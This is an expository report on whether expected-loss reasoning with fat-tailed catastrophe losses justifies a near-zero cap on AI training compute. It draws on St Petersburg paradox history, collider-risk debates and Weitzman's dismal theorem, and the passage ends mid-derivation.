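# Fat-tailed catastrophe losses and whether expected-loss reasoning demands a near-zero compute cap

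## How an expected-loss calculation sets a compute cap

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI system. Its supporters fear that a sufficiently capable system could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. But a cap would also forgo whatever good the stronger systems would have done. Economists and insurers use expected-loss reasoning for choices of this kind. They count forgone benefits as losses, multiply the size of each possible loss by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the lowest total. This works tolerably well for floods and factory accidents, but it is harder to apply to extinction, which many people regard as a loss without limit. Even a tiny probability of such a loss seems to outweigh any benefit a looser cap could offer, so the best choice under this method appears to be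 the strictest cap available, perhaps one close to zero.

### What a cap forbids

AI developers count training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as a multiplication, and a system's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. This total is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion operations a second. In a week, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Because training totals are so large, a logarithmic scale is more convenient. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the cap, so that x = 24 means a cap of 10^24 FLOP and each increase of 1 in x allows ten times as much training compute.

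Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of training runs, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 units of x a year. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts the leading models of late 2026 at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

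Several laws already impose duties on developers whose models pass a training-compute threshold, but none of them caps compute for developers that meet those duties. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, and the provider takes on extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. California's law of September 2025, which the law firm Orrick summarises in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), puts obligations on developers of models above 10^26 operations.

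A cap removes that freedom. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that would prohibit all new training above a set threshold, with a suggested value of 10^24 FLOP, about a thousandth of Sacks's figure. Training runs in a band below the threshold would need advance approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using current AI applications, so the world would give up only systems it does not yet have. The paper lists this loss among the plan's drawbacks.

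The cap applies to training compute because developers can estimate it before they start, from the design of the model and the amount of data. Outsiders can check it too, since a company that rents out chips can see how heavily they are being used without seeing the model. Prohibiting dangerous capabilities directly would be more natural, but developers find out what a system can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after they have released it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote the draft treaty, argues in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that this may be too late, because nobody may be able to contain a dangerous system once it exists.

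Compute is a poor proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations in which more compute goes with lower training error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but each correlation is loose. They conclude that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and should generally let capability tests decide which safety measures to require. A permanent prohibition relies on compute more heavily than that. But capability tests need a finished model, and for someone who thinks the finished model is itself the hazard, they come too late. This is probably the main reason why anyone would cap compute rather than just use it to trigger inspections.

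### Danger onset and the total cost of a cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that negotiators would lose a great deal of value by setting the compute cap too low and risk disaster by setting it too high. It adds that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take.

The danger onset is the amount of training compute at which a system could cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows this amount, but people can assign probabilities to its possible values. F(x) is the probability that the danger onset lies at or below a cap of x. F(x) never falls as the cap rises, but it may never reach 100%, since perhaps no amount of training with present methods would produce a system that could cause a catastrophe.

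The danger onset also falls over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year as algorithms and data improve, and it thinks the recent rate is faster. A threefold fall is almost half a unit of x. A fixed FLOP cap would therefore allow more capable systems every year, which is why the draft treaty restricts research on algorithms as well as training. The calculation below is for a single point in time, with algorithms held fixed.

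Now write K(x) for the benefit that the world forgoes under a cap at x, and L for the size of the catastrophic loss in the same units. The total cost of the cap is

T(x) = K(x) + L · F(x)

and the best cap, by this reckoning, is the one with the smallest total. Loosening the cap lowers K and raises F.

The formula is crude because it treats F(x) as the probability of the catastrophe itself. This assumes that somebody will train right up to the cap and that any system past the danger onset will cause the catastrophe. If only one such system in ten would do so, the second term shrinks to a tenth, just as if L were a tenth as large.

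An example with three caps and invented numbers shows how the sum behaves. The units do not matter as long as benefits and losses share them.

| Cap | Benefit forgone (K) | Probability of catastrophe (F) | Total cost if L = 50 | Total cost if L = 200 | Total cost if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 0.1% | 10.05 | 10.2 | **11** |
| Middle | 4 | 1% | 4.5 | **6** | 14 |
| Loose | 0 | 5% | **2.5** | 10 | 50 |

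With a loss of 50, the loose cap is best. A 5% chance of losing 50 is an expected loss of 2.5, and either tighter cap would give up more in benefits than it would save in expected loss. The middle cap is best at a loss of 200, and the strict cap at 1,000. The probabilities and benefits are the same in all three columns, so the best cap changes only because L does.

Moving from the loose cap to the middle one gives up 4 units of benefit and removes 4 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile once the loss exceeds 100. Moving from the middle cap to the strict one gives up another 6 units and removes only 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile once the loss exceeds about 667. The strict cap remains the best of the three for any larger finite loss, but a still stricter cap that lowered the probability further would be better if the loss were large enough.

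This result, in which the strictest available cap comes out best, is the collapse. The arithmetic is correct, and someone who believes the loss is 1,000 and accepts the other numbers ought to prefer that cap. The worry is that with extinction in the sum, the other numbers hardly seem to matter. Two people could disagree tenfold about the benefits of AI, or about the danger onset, and a large enough L would still lead both to the same cap.

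### Three claims about the size of the loss

So the compute cap depends heavily on what people mean when they call the loss from extinction enormous. They may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse because each can be expressed as "extinction outweighs everything else".

The most modest claim is that the loss, L, is finite but very large. Whether L is a thousand or a trillion, the sum works as it does in the table. Anyone who makes this claim needs to estimate L, and a critic can reply with a lower estimate. Whether the calculation then produces a near-zero cap depends on how L compares with the switching points, which depend on K and F.

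A much stronger claim is that the loss is infinite, meaning that no finite benefit could make up for the end of humanity. This is a judgement about value that no measurement of AI systems would settle. If the loss is infinite, the formula can no longer rank the caps. Even the strict cap leaves a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and 0.1% of an infinite loss is infinite, so all three totals in the table become infinite.

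The average loss can also be infinite even when every possible loss is finite. This matters because the L in the formula stands for the average when the size of the loss is uncertain. Suppose the loss is always at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds any larger level is one divided by that level, so it has a one in ten chance of exceeding 10 and a one in a million chance of exceeding a million. If we count every loss above 1,000 as exactly 1,000, the average is about 7.9. Raising that limit to a million gives an average of 14.8, and raising it to a billion gives 21.7. Each thousandfold increase adds another 6.9 because larger losses are rarer only in proportion to their size. The average keeps growing without bound as the limit rises, so with no limit it is infinite.

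Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1. In general, the probability of a loss above ℓ is ℓ^(−k), where k is the tail index, and the average loss is infinite whenever k is 1 or less. When it is infinite, Experts in Uncertainty's *Fat Tails and Tail Dependence* notes, historical averages never stabilize, because sooner or later one new observation outweighs all the earlier ones. A catastrophe that can happen only once has no historical average, so a claim about k has to come from a model or from somebody's judgement.

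This last claim is partly statistical, and evidence or a physical limit on the damage could refute it. Neither would count against the view that extinction is infinitely bad.

### Fat and thin tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its extreme outcomes. In an exponential tail, each step outward of a fixed length cuts the remaining probability by the same factor. A thin tail shrinks at least that fast, and a fat tail shrinks more slowly. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009), which brought fat tails into the economics of catastrophe, uses essentially this definition. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has thin tails. The Pareto distribution has a fat tail, in which each doubling of the outcome's size cuts the remaining probability by the same factor.

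Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, notes that "fat tail" has no generally accepted definition. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, reserve the term for tails that shrink like a Pareto distribution's, which excludes in-between cases such as the lognormal. The rest of this report uses the broader definition, which counts the lognormal as fat-tailed.

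Fat-tailed and thin-tailed distributions can look almost the same near the middle. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a fat-tailed Pareto curve and a thin-tailed normal curve to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so that both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The curves diverge at higher temperatures.

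| Warming of at least | Pareto (fat tail) | Normal (thin tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

The fat-tailed probability is three times the thin-tailed one at 6°C, 20,000 times at 10°C, and more than 20 million times at 12°C. An analyst with good data only up to 4.5°C could not tell the curves apart, and would have to choose on other grounds between a probability of about one in seventy and one of less than one in a million for 10°C.

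Where there are enough records, they offer a rough test of whether a quantity is fat-tailed. Conte and Kelly point out that new records in a thin-tailed quantity tend to beat the old ones narrowly. The most intense hurricane on record, Patricia, had a central pressure only 1.1% below that of the previous record holder. But among storms since 1980, Katrina did 10% more damage than the second most damaging, which did 44% more than the third. Hurricane intensity looks thin-tailed while the damage it causes looks fat-tailed, so it matters which quantity is being discussed. For a compute cap, the relevant quantity is the loss L. A fat tail in the danger onset would affect F instead.

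A fat-tailed distribution can have a finite average. The Pareto curve in the table does, with a tail index of about 3, and *Fat-Tailed Distributions* gives the example of a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution, with a shape parameter of 1/4, whose average and variance are both finite. Nordhaus makes the same point about policy, arguing that expected losses are infinite only if exposure is unlimited and the tail is fat enough. So the claim that AI risk is fat-tailed does not by itself justify the strictest cap. The remaining question is whether any of the three claims about the loss is true of an AI catastrophe and, if one is, whether it would make expected-loss reasoning require a cap near zero or yield no answer.

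## 1713 to 2008: infinite expectations and probabilities small enough to ignore

Finite outcomes with an infinite average are an old puzzle. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a version with dice in a letter to a colleague in September 1713, and Gabriel Cramer replaced the dice with a coin in 1728. They also suggested the two main ways to keep the average finite. Cramer proposed limiting how much any outcome can matter, and Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring outcomes that are too improbable.

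### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's wager

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the modern version. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n dollars, and the probability of this is 1/2^n. The expected winnings are

½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

So a player who decides by expected winnings should pay any price to play, despite a 75% chance of winning $4 or less. The chance of winning at least a given amount halves whenever the amount doubles, as in a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.

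In 1738, Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered that people should value money by its logarithm, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of value. His answer appeared in the St Petersburg journal that gave the game its name. A prize of 2^n dollars is n doublings of a single dollar and has probability 1/2^n, so the expected number of doublings is the sum of n/2^n over all n, which is 2. For a player who owns nothing else, the game is therefore worth the same as a certain $4.

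This works only because the prizes grow slowly enough, as the mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prize is 10^(2^n) dollars, so the first three prizes are $100, $10,000 and $100 million. Their base-10 logarithms are 2, 4 and 8, so the expected value is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. The same problem arises on any scale of value with no upper limit, because for every n some prize is worth at least 2^n units, and a game that offers those prizes has infinite expected value. Only a bounded scale avoids this, such as the one given by Cramer's limit, on which no fortune is worth more than ten or twenty million coins.

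The same reasoning applies to losses on any scale with no worst outcome. Bernoulli's logarithm is such a scale. It reduces the weight of large gains, but it falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, which makes ruin infinitely bad.

One practical objection is that nobody could pay the larger prizes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey said that anyone who offers the game is lying about the size of their bank. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that a player who gives the offer any chance of being genuine still has an infinite expectation, since any positive fraction of infinity is infinite. The same problem arises when an analyst relies on a physical limit on damage to keep expected loss finite. If the analyst is 99% sure of the limit and gives the other 1% to a model with an infinite average loss, the overall average is still infinite.

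In Pascal's wager, published in 1670, a single outcome has infinite value. Blaise Pascal argued that a believer gives up only finite pleasures if God does not exist and gains infinite happiness if God does, so even a small probability of God's existence makes belief the better bet. People who regard extinction as infinitely bad reason in the same way, with a loss in place of the gain. But by the same arithmetic, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe is as good a bet as committing to belief, because half of an infinite expectation is still infinite.

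Standard expected-utility theory rules out infinite stakes with its continuity axiom. If a person prefers C to B and B to A, the axiom requires some gamble between A and C that the person finds exactly as good as B. If A is $1, B is $2 and C is infinitely good, no such gamble exists, because any chance of C, however small, makes the gamble better than $2, and no chance of C leaves only $1. Someone who believes in infinite stakes has to reject the axiom, and may well see no reason to accept it.

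### Buffon's rule

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon argued in an essay of 1777 that people should ignore probabilities of 1 in 10,000 or smaller (translated in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*). He reasoned that people fear nothing more than death. Mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 against a man of 56 dying within the next day, yet a healthy man of that age does not worry about it. Buffon concluded that he should not worry about an equal or smaller chance of anything else.

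Under this rule, only the first thirteen terms of the St Petersburg game count, because the first heads comes on toss 13 with probability 1 in 8,192 and on toss 14 with probability 1 in 16,384. The game is therefore worth $13. Buffon also had a child play it 2,048 times, with prizes starting at one coin, and the average winnings were just under five coins.

Daniel Bernoulli approved of Buffon's method but not his number. He wrote to Buffon in 1762 that the tables include people who are already ill, and that 1 in 100,000 would be more accurate for the healthy. Buffon thought the difference unimportant, and for this game it is, since the lower threshold raises the price only from $13 to $16. But for a single enormous loss, the choice of threshold could determine whether the loss counts at all. Under Buffon's threshold, a 1 in 11,000 chance of extinction is ignored, while a 1 in 9,000 chance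 counts in full.

*On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, an old actuarial treatise, dismisses the fraction as arbitrary and mentions that Condorcet used another method and got a very different one. The historian Edward Gibbon attacked the reasoning behind the original fraction in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, replying that people ignore the chance of dying today because they do not think about it. If a public lottery were to choose one person in ten thousand for immediate death, he asked, would we be "perfectly easy" with our names on the tickets?

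The rule also depends on how one divides the risk. The man who ignores a 1 in 10,190 chance of death every morning faces about a 3.5% chance over a year, far above the threshold. Similarly, each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, yet one of them is certain to occur. Philosophers still defend versions of the rule, as Smith (2022) does in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, but they have to say which outcomes to group together before comparing a probability with the threshold.

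### Regulators' probability floors

Government agencies routinely use such thresholds, called de minimis risk levels. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, collects examples from the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency does not require the clean-up of an inactive waste site if the site adds less than one in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of a person with the highest reasonable exposure. The Food and Drug Administration applies the same threshold to some carcinogenic food additives. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration acts on workplace carcinogens at a risk of around one in a thousand. Army engineers have designed many levees to withstand a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year, and ignored larger floods.

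The cancer figures measure the risk to one person and leave out how many people share it. A one-in-a-million risk to each of 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths. Roughly 8,000 people will die if the risks are independent, but if the risk is a single event that would kill everyone, almost certainly nobody will die, with a one-in-a-million chance that everybody will. An agency that applied the cancer threshold to extinction would treat that chance as zero.

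Adler, a legal scholar, argues that a fully rational decision-maker would have no use for a floor below which probabilities are ignored. In an expected-welfare calculation, an outcome matters less as it becomes less likely, but it never suddenly stops mattering. He finds no better support for a floor in theories based on rights. If someone plays Russian roulette with you for thrills, using a bomb with a one in ten million chance of exploding, and it explodes, the low odds hardly excuse them.

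The remaining defence of ignoring remote possibilities is that it saves officials time. But tossing a coin would save even more, so its defenders need a way to tell which shortcuts are accurate enough, and Adler says that nobody has one. Checking whether a shortcut is worthwhile can take more work than doing the full calculation. The choice of any particular probability floor is therefore arbitrary, an objection that Weitzman also raised in climate economics. Adler adds that a floor can badly distort an estimate when the ignored outcomes have a non-trivial combined probability and differ greatly in value from the rest. Extinction certainly meets the second condition, which makes it a poor candidate for this kind of shortcut.

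### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director convened four physicists to examine the possibility. In September they reported that there was no reason for delay, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

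In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues consider three dangers. A collision might create a black hole. It might tip empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet could absorb one nucleus after another until it had converted the whole planet. The physicists thought theory made all three extremely implausible, but they also looked for evidence that did not rest on theory alone.

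The physicists' evidence came from cosmic rays, which have been producing similar collisions for billions of years. About 10^47 comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, against some 2 × 10^11 planned for RHIC. Since space is still intact, the physicists put the probability of the second danger, that RHIC would disrupt space, below 2 × 10^-36.

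Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon's survival to estimate a bound on the risk from strangelets. Cosmic-ray iron has struck iron in the lunar soil about 10^28 times at energies that older accelerators could reach. They divided that number by a million to allow for strangelets that would break up before coming to rest, which leaves 10^22 effective trials. The Moon has not turned into strange matter, so the chance per collision is probably below 10^-22. Multiplying by the 2 × 10^11 collisions in RHIC's ten-year life gives a bound of 2 × 10^-11 for the whole period.

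Stricter assumptions about which collisions resemble RHIC's leave fewer natural trials, which weakens the bound. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used stars instead. Strangelets made in space would end up in newly forming stars and blow them up, so the observed rate of supernovae limits how often this can happen. The last column below shows each bound multiplied by a world population of 6 billion.

| Natural collisions that count as evidence | Upper bound on the probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths at the bound |
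|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, Moon, lower energies | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
| Gold on gold, in space | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |
| Heavy nuclei such as gold on iron, Moon, lower energies | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, Moon, RHIC energies | 10^-5 | 60,000 |
| Heavy nuclei such as gold on iron, Moon, RHIC energies | none | no limit below 6 billion |

In the first version of its review, the Brookhaven panel described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that nobody can call a probability small without considering what it is a probability of. Dar and his colleagues had called their bound of 2 × 10^-8 safe and stringent, but Kent multiplied it by the world's population and found that it allows an expected 120 deaths. No government would have approved RHIC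 if it were certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula thought the multiplication was absurd. After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven panel withdrew its reassuring descriptions and declined to set an acceptable level of risk.

Kent argued that if an upper bound on the probability is the whole case for safety, it has to be low enough that we would go ahead even if the probability were exactly that high. He did not claim that the danger was real, and the true probability may have been far below the bound, or zero. The panel replied that its case rested mainly on theory.

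Kent derived an acceptable level of risk from British rules on nuclear waste, under which the risk of an accident that might kill about five people should be reduced to below one in a million a year. For 6 billion deaths, the equivalent limit is about 10^-15 a year. He then counted future generations. If 10 billion people at a time could live for a century each until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, its destruction would mean the loss of 10^17 lives, and the limit would fall to about 10^-22 a year. The acceptable probability is inversely proportional to the loss, so no probability above zero would be acceptable if the loss were infinite.

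### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even a bound of 10^-22 would be reassuring only if the argument behind it were sound. Kent had warned in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that, with a global catastrophe at stake, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned the worry into a formula, just as the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was about to start near Geneva. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

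P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is right. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total probability, making it about a thousand times the reported figure.

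One in a thousand is not a harsh estimate of how often scientists get things wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The supernova argument for RHIC has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to 0.3%. Weapons designers, who had strong reason to be careful, expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7.

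The RHIC argument did have a gap, which the experts had missed. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. They repaired the argument using estimates of when planets form, and still found a reassuringly low risk, below 10^-12 a year.

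If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower, whereas a reported risk of 10% could just as well be too high as too low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of a safety study for the LHC, once spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. A calculation may well give such a number, but nobody can be that sure the calculation is correct. A probability floor is therefore harder to apply than it looks, since a reported risk far below one in a million does not show that the actual risk is also below one in a million.

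Better evidence can shrink the error term. Ord and colleagues praise Mangano's study with Steven Giddings for offering three arguments that black holes made by the LHC would be harmless, all of which would have to fail for the LHC to be dangerous. First, several theories predict that any black hole would evaporate at once. Second, if it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Third, if it lost its charge, either it would grow too slowly to matter or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

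The weak point in the formula is P(X | not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, this term must be below 0.15%. They think a figure that low needs a substantial argument to justify it. But a mistake in a proof of safety does not make the machine dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues had made a similar point about their own bounds, saying that the odd assumptions that would undermine the evidence from the Moon would not make strangelets more likely. Someone who finds the theoretical case against strangelets convincing on other grounds could reasonably put the term far below 0.15%, although that judgement may also be wrong.

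If every argument might be flawed, perhaps no action is safe enough, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two expected losses cancel. A collider is different because physicists could describe, step by step, how a strangelet would consume the Earth, and no one had a comparable account of how leaving RHIC switched off would lead to disaster. The expected losses may still partly cancel. Kent conceded that discoveries at RHIC might one day save or make possible a vast number of lives, and that the chance of this, though perhaps small, need not be small compared with 10^-15.

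## 2007 to 2009: Weitzman's dismal theorem

Ord and colleagues allowed for a mistake behind a single reported probability. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, had already considered errors in estimating the spread of a whole range of outcomes. He was writing about climate policy, where economists were then arguing mainly about the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for arriving later. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, argued that rare disasters could matter more than the discount rate. That paper and the revised version he published in 2009 both contain what he called the dismal theorem. Under the theorem, if people have to estimate the spread of future outcomes from limited data, and nothing limits how bad those outcomes can be, the value of protection against them can grow without limit.

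### What a sure unit is worth in an uncertain future

The model has two dates, the present and a time about two centuries later, and a single representative person. The person consumes 1 today and an uncertain amount C in the future, after any climate damage. The value of consuming C is

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

where η is relative risk aversion, a number for how fast the value of extra consumption rises as consumption falls. A little extra consumption is worth C^(−η), the slope of this curve. With η = 2, which Weitzman considered plausible, someone whose consumption halves values an extra unit four times as much as before. At 1% of today's consumption, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm corresponds to η = 1.

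Weitzman then asked how much the person would give up now for one unit of consumption that is certain to arrive in the future. He used this price as a stand-in for the value of protection generally, because a sure unit is worth most in the futures where people have least. Let Y be the natural logarithm of C, so that Y = 0 means no change from today. Then C^(−η) equals exp(−ηY), and the price is

β · average of exp(−ηY)

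where β is the discount for the delay. Each fall of 1 in Y leaves 37% of the previous consumption and, with η = 2, multiplies the value of an extra unit by 7.4. Since β multiplies the whole average, discounting can shrink a finite price but cannot make an infinite one finite.

Economists often assume that Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The average is then exp(−ημ + ½η²s²), which is always finite but very sensitive to errors in s. For μ = 0 and η = 2, it simplifies to exp(2s²), which is 7.4 if s is 1, about 3,000 if s is 2, and 66 million if s is 3.

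### From a bell curve to a fat tail

In practice people have to estimate s, and Weitzman supposed that they do so from n observations, which he loosely compared to scientific studies. They begin with a prior, a distribution describing their beliefs before they see the data, and update it by Bayes' rule. He used a prior proportional to s^(−k), where a larger k gives less weight to large spreads. An advantage of such priors is that conclusions do not depend on the units of measurement.

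Each observation makes a very large spread less credible, but only by a limited amount. A normal curve with a large s is wide and has a height proportional to 1/s, so each observation multiplies the weight on large spreads by about 1/s. After n observations, that weight falls as s^(−(n+k)). With ten observations and k = 1, doubling a large s divides its weight by about 2,000. But doubling s from 3 to 6 multiplies exp(2s²) by more than 10^23. The central step of the proof is that an exponential eventually outgrows any fixed power, so the average over all possible values of s is infinite, however many observations there are.

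Working out the distribution of Y itself gives the same result. Averaging normal curves of different widths produces a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal curve in the middle but has fat tails, because only the widest curves contribute much far from the centre. With k = 1, its density at a distance y from the mean eventually falls as y^(−(n+1)).

Suppose ten observations around a known mean of zero give an estimated spread of 1. The last two columns below show the value of an extra unit multiplied by the density at each point, first for a normal curve with a known spread of 1 and then for the Student-t.

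| Fall in log consumption | Share of consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Value × normal density | Value × Student-t density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 7.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 22,000 | 0.03 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 490 million | 4 × 10^-14 | 350 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 2 × 10^17 | 10^-70 | 120 million |

The worst outcomes add almost nothing to the average under the normal curve, but under the Student-t each successively worse outcome adds more than the one before. In a 2011 article, Weitzman described this as a race in the extreme tail between how quickly probabilities decline and how quickly damages increase.

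The result still holds with more data, but it depends on larger falls in consumption. With 1,000 observations, the weighted value shrinks until log consumption has fallen by nearly 500, then starts to rise. By that point, consumption is about 10^-216 of today's level, a far smaller fraction than one atom is of the observable universe. The infinity is mathematically sound, but with that much data it comes entirely from levels of consumption that have no physical meaning.

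Weitzman credited others with much of the mathematics. John Geweke had found the example with the normal and Student-t distributions. According to *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (Geweke 2001), whether expected utility exists under constant relative risk aversion can depend on small changes in the distributions or in prior information. Michael Schwarz had proved a more general result in his 1999 Stanford doctoral dissertation, *Decision Making Under Extreme Uncertainty*. Under broad conditions, uncertainty about the scale of a distribution produces a power-law tail, whatever its original shape. This holds even for a distribution with a definite worst case, such as a uniform distribution, because someone who does not know the scale does not know how bad the worst case is.

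The theorem also does not need η to be constant, as long as it stays above some positive number when consumption approaches zero. An analyst who keeps such a utility function can get a finite answer only by using a prior in which the probability of a large spread s falls faster than any power of s. Weitzman replied that the answer would then depend on that prior, and the data could not settle which prior to use.

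In this argument, log consumption has a fat tail, and the harm has a much fatter one. In the example with ten observations, the value of an extra unit of consumption is only about 500 times less likely to exceed a trillion than to exceed a million. Under a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, it would be a million times less likely. Even a thin tail in log consumption can make the average harm infinite, because the harm can grow faster than its probability falls. This would happen if each further one-unit fall in log consumption were 4.5 times less likely but raised the value of an extra unit of consumption 7.4-fold.

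### The minimum consumption D and the parameter λ

Weitzman did not think that anyone should pay an infinite price. Weitzman (2013), in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, called such a result "absurd" when it implied an infinite payment to avoid one unit of carbon dioxide. In the 2007 and 2009 papers he made the price finite by adding a minimum level of consumption, D, below which the person dies. Death has a value of zero, and for η = 2 the value of any consumption above D becomes

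U(C) = 1/D − 1/C

To choose D, Weitzman borrowed the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on safety. It is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Someone who gives up $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death implicitly values a statistical life at $10 million. In his 2011 article, Weitzman used $10 million for the United States, about 200 times average yearly income. In 2009 he had used 100 times yearly consumption.

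Weitzman's parameter λ, which he called VSL-like, is the equivalent for a whole civilisation. It is the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower probability of the end of civilisation, in multiples of yearly consumption per person. No study had measured λ. Weitzman took 100 as a starting point, but thought the loss of civilisation, or of life on Earth, presumably called for a much higher number, and used 1,000 as an example.

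The model turns λ into a minimum level of consumption:

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

With η = 2, this is 1/(1 + λ), or about 1% of today's consumption for λ = 100 and 0.1% for λ = 1,000. An analyst who accepts these figures has to consider losses of up to 99% or 99.9% of consumption before cutting off the tail. Weitzman said that no existing climate model did anything like this.

Formally, the dismal theorem is that for any fixed n and k, the price of a sure future unit goes to infinity as λ does. For finite λ the price is finite but can be very sensitive to λ. In the example with ten observations and no discounting, the price is about 22 for λ = 100, 70 for λ = 1,000 and 380 for λ = 10,000. For all three values of λ, the price would be about 7.4 if people knew that the spread was exactly 1, and close to 7.4 with 1,000 observations.

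So for any given λ, enough data make the exact minimum irrelevant, but however much data there are, a large enough λ makes it matter again. This was Weitzman's main point, and he complained in 2011 that the argument about infinity had distracted people from it. An analyst can easily remove the infinity by bounding the utility function, cutting off the distribution or choosing a stricter prior, but the answer may then depend mainly on a limit the analyst chose for convenience.

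### How much to pay to remove a catastrophe

The same utility function gives a price for removing a catastrophe of known probability. Suppose there is a probability q that everyone dies, and people can remove it entirely by giving up a share w of their consumption. The most they would pay is the share that makes certain survival on 1 − w exactly as good as consuming 1 with a probability q of death:

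U(1 − w) = (1 − q) · U(1)

With η = 2, 1/D is 1 + λ, so U(1) = λ and U(1 − w) = 1 + λ − 1/(1 − w). Substituting these gives 1/(1 − w) = 1 + qλ, and therefore

w = qλ / (1 + qλ)

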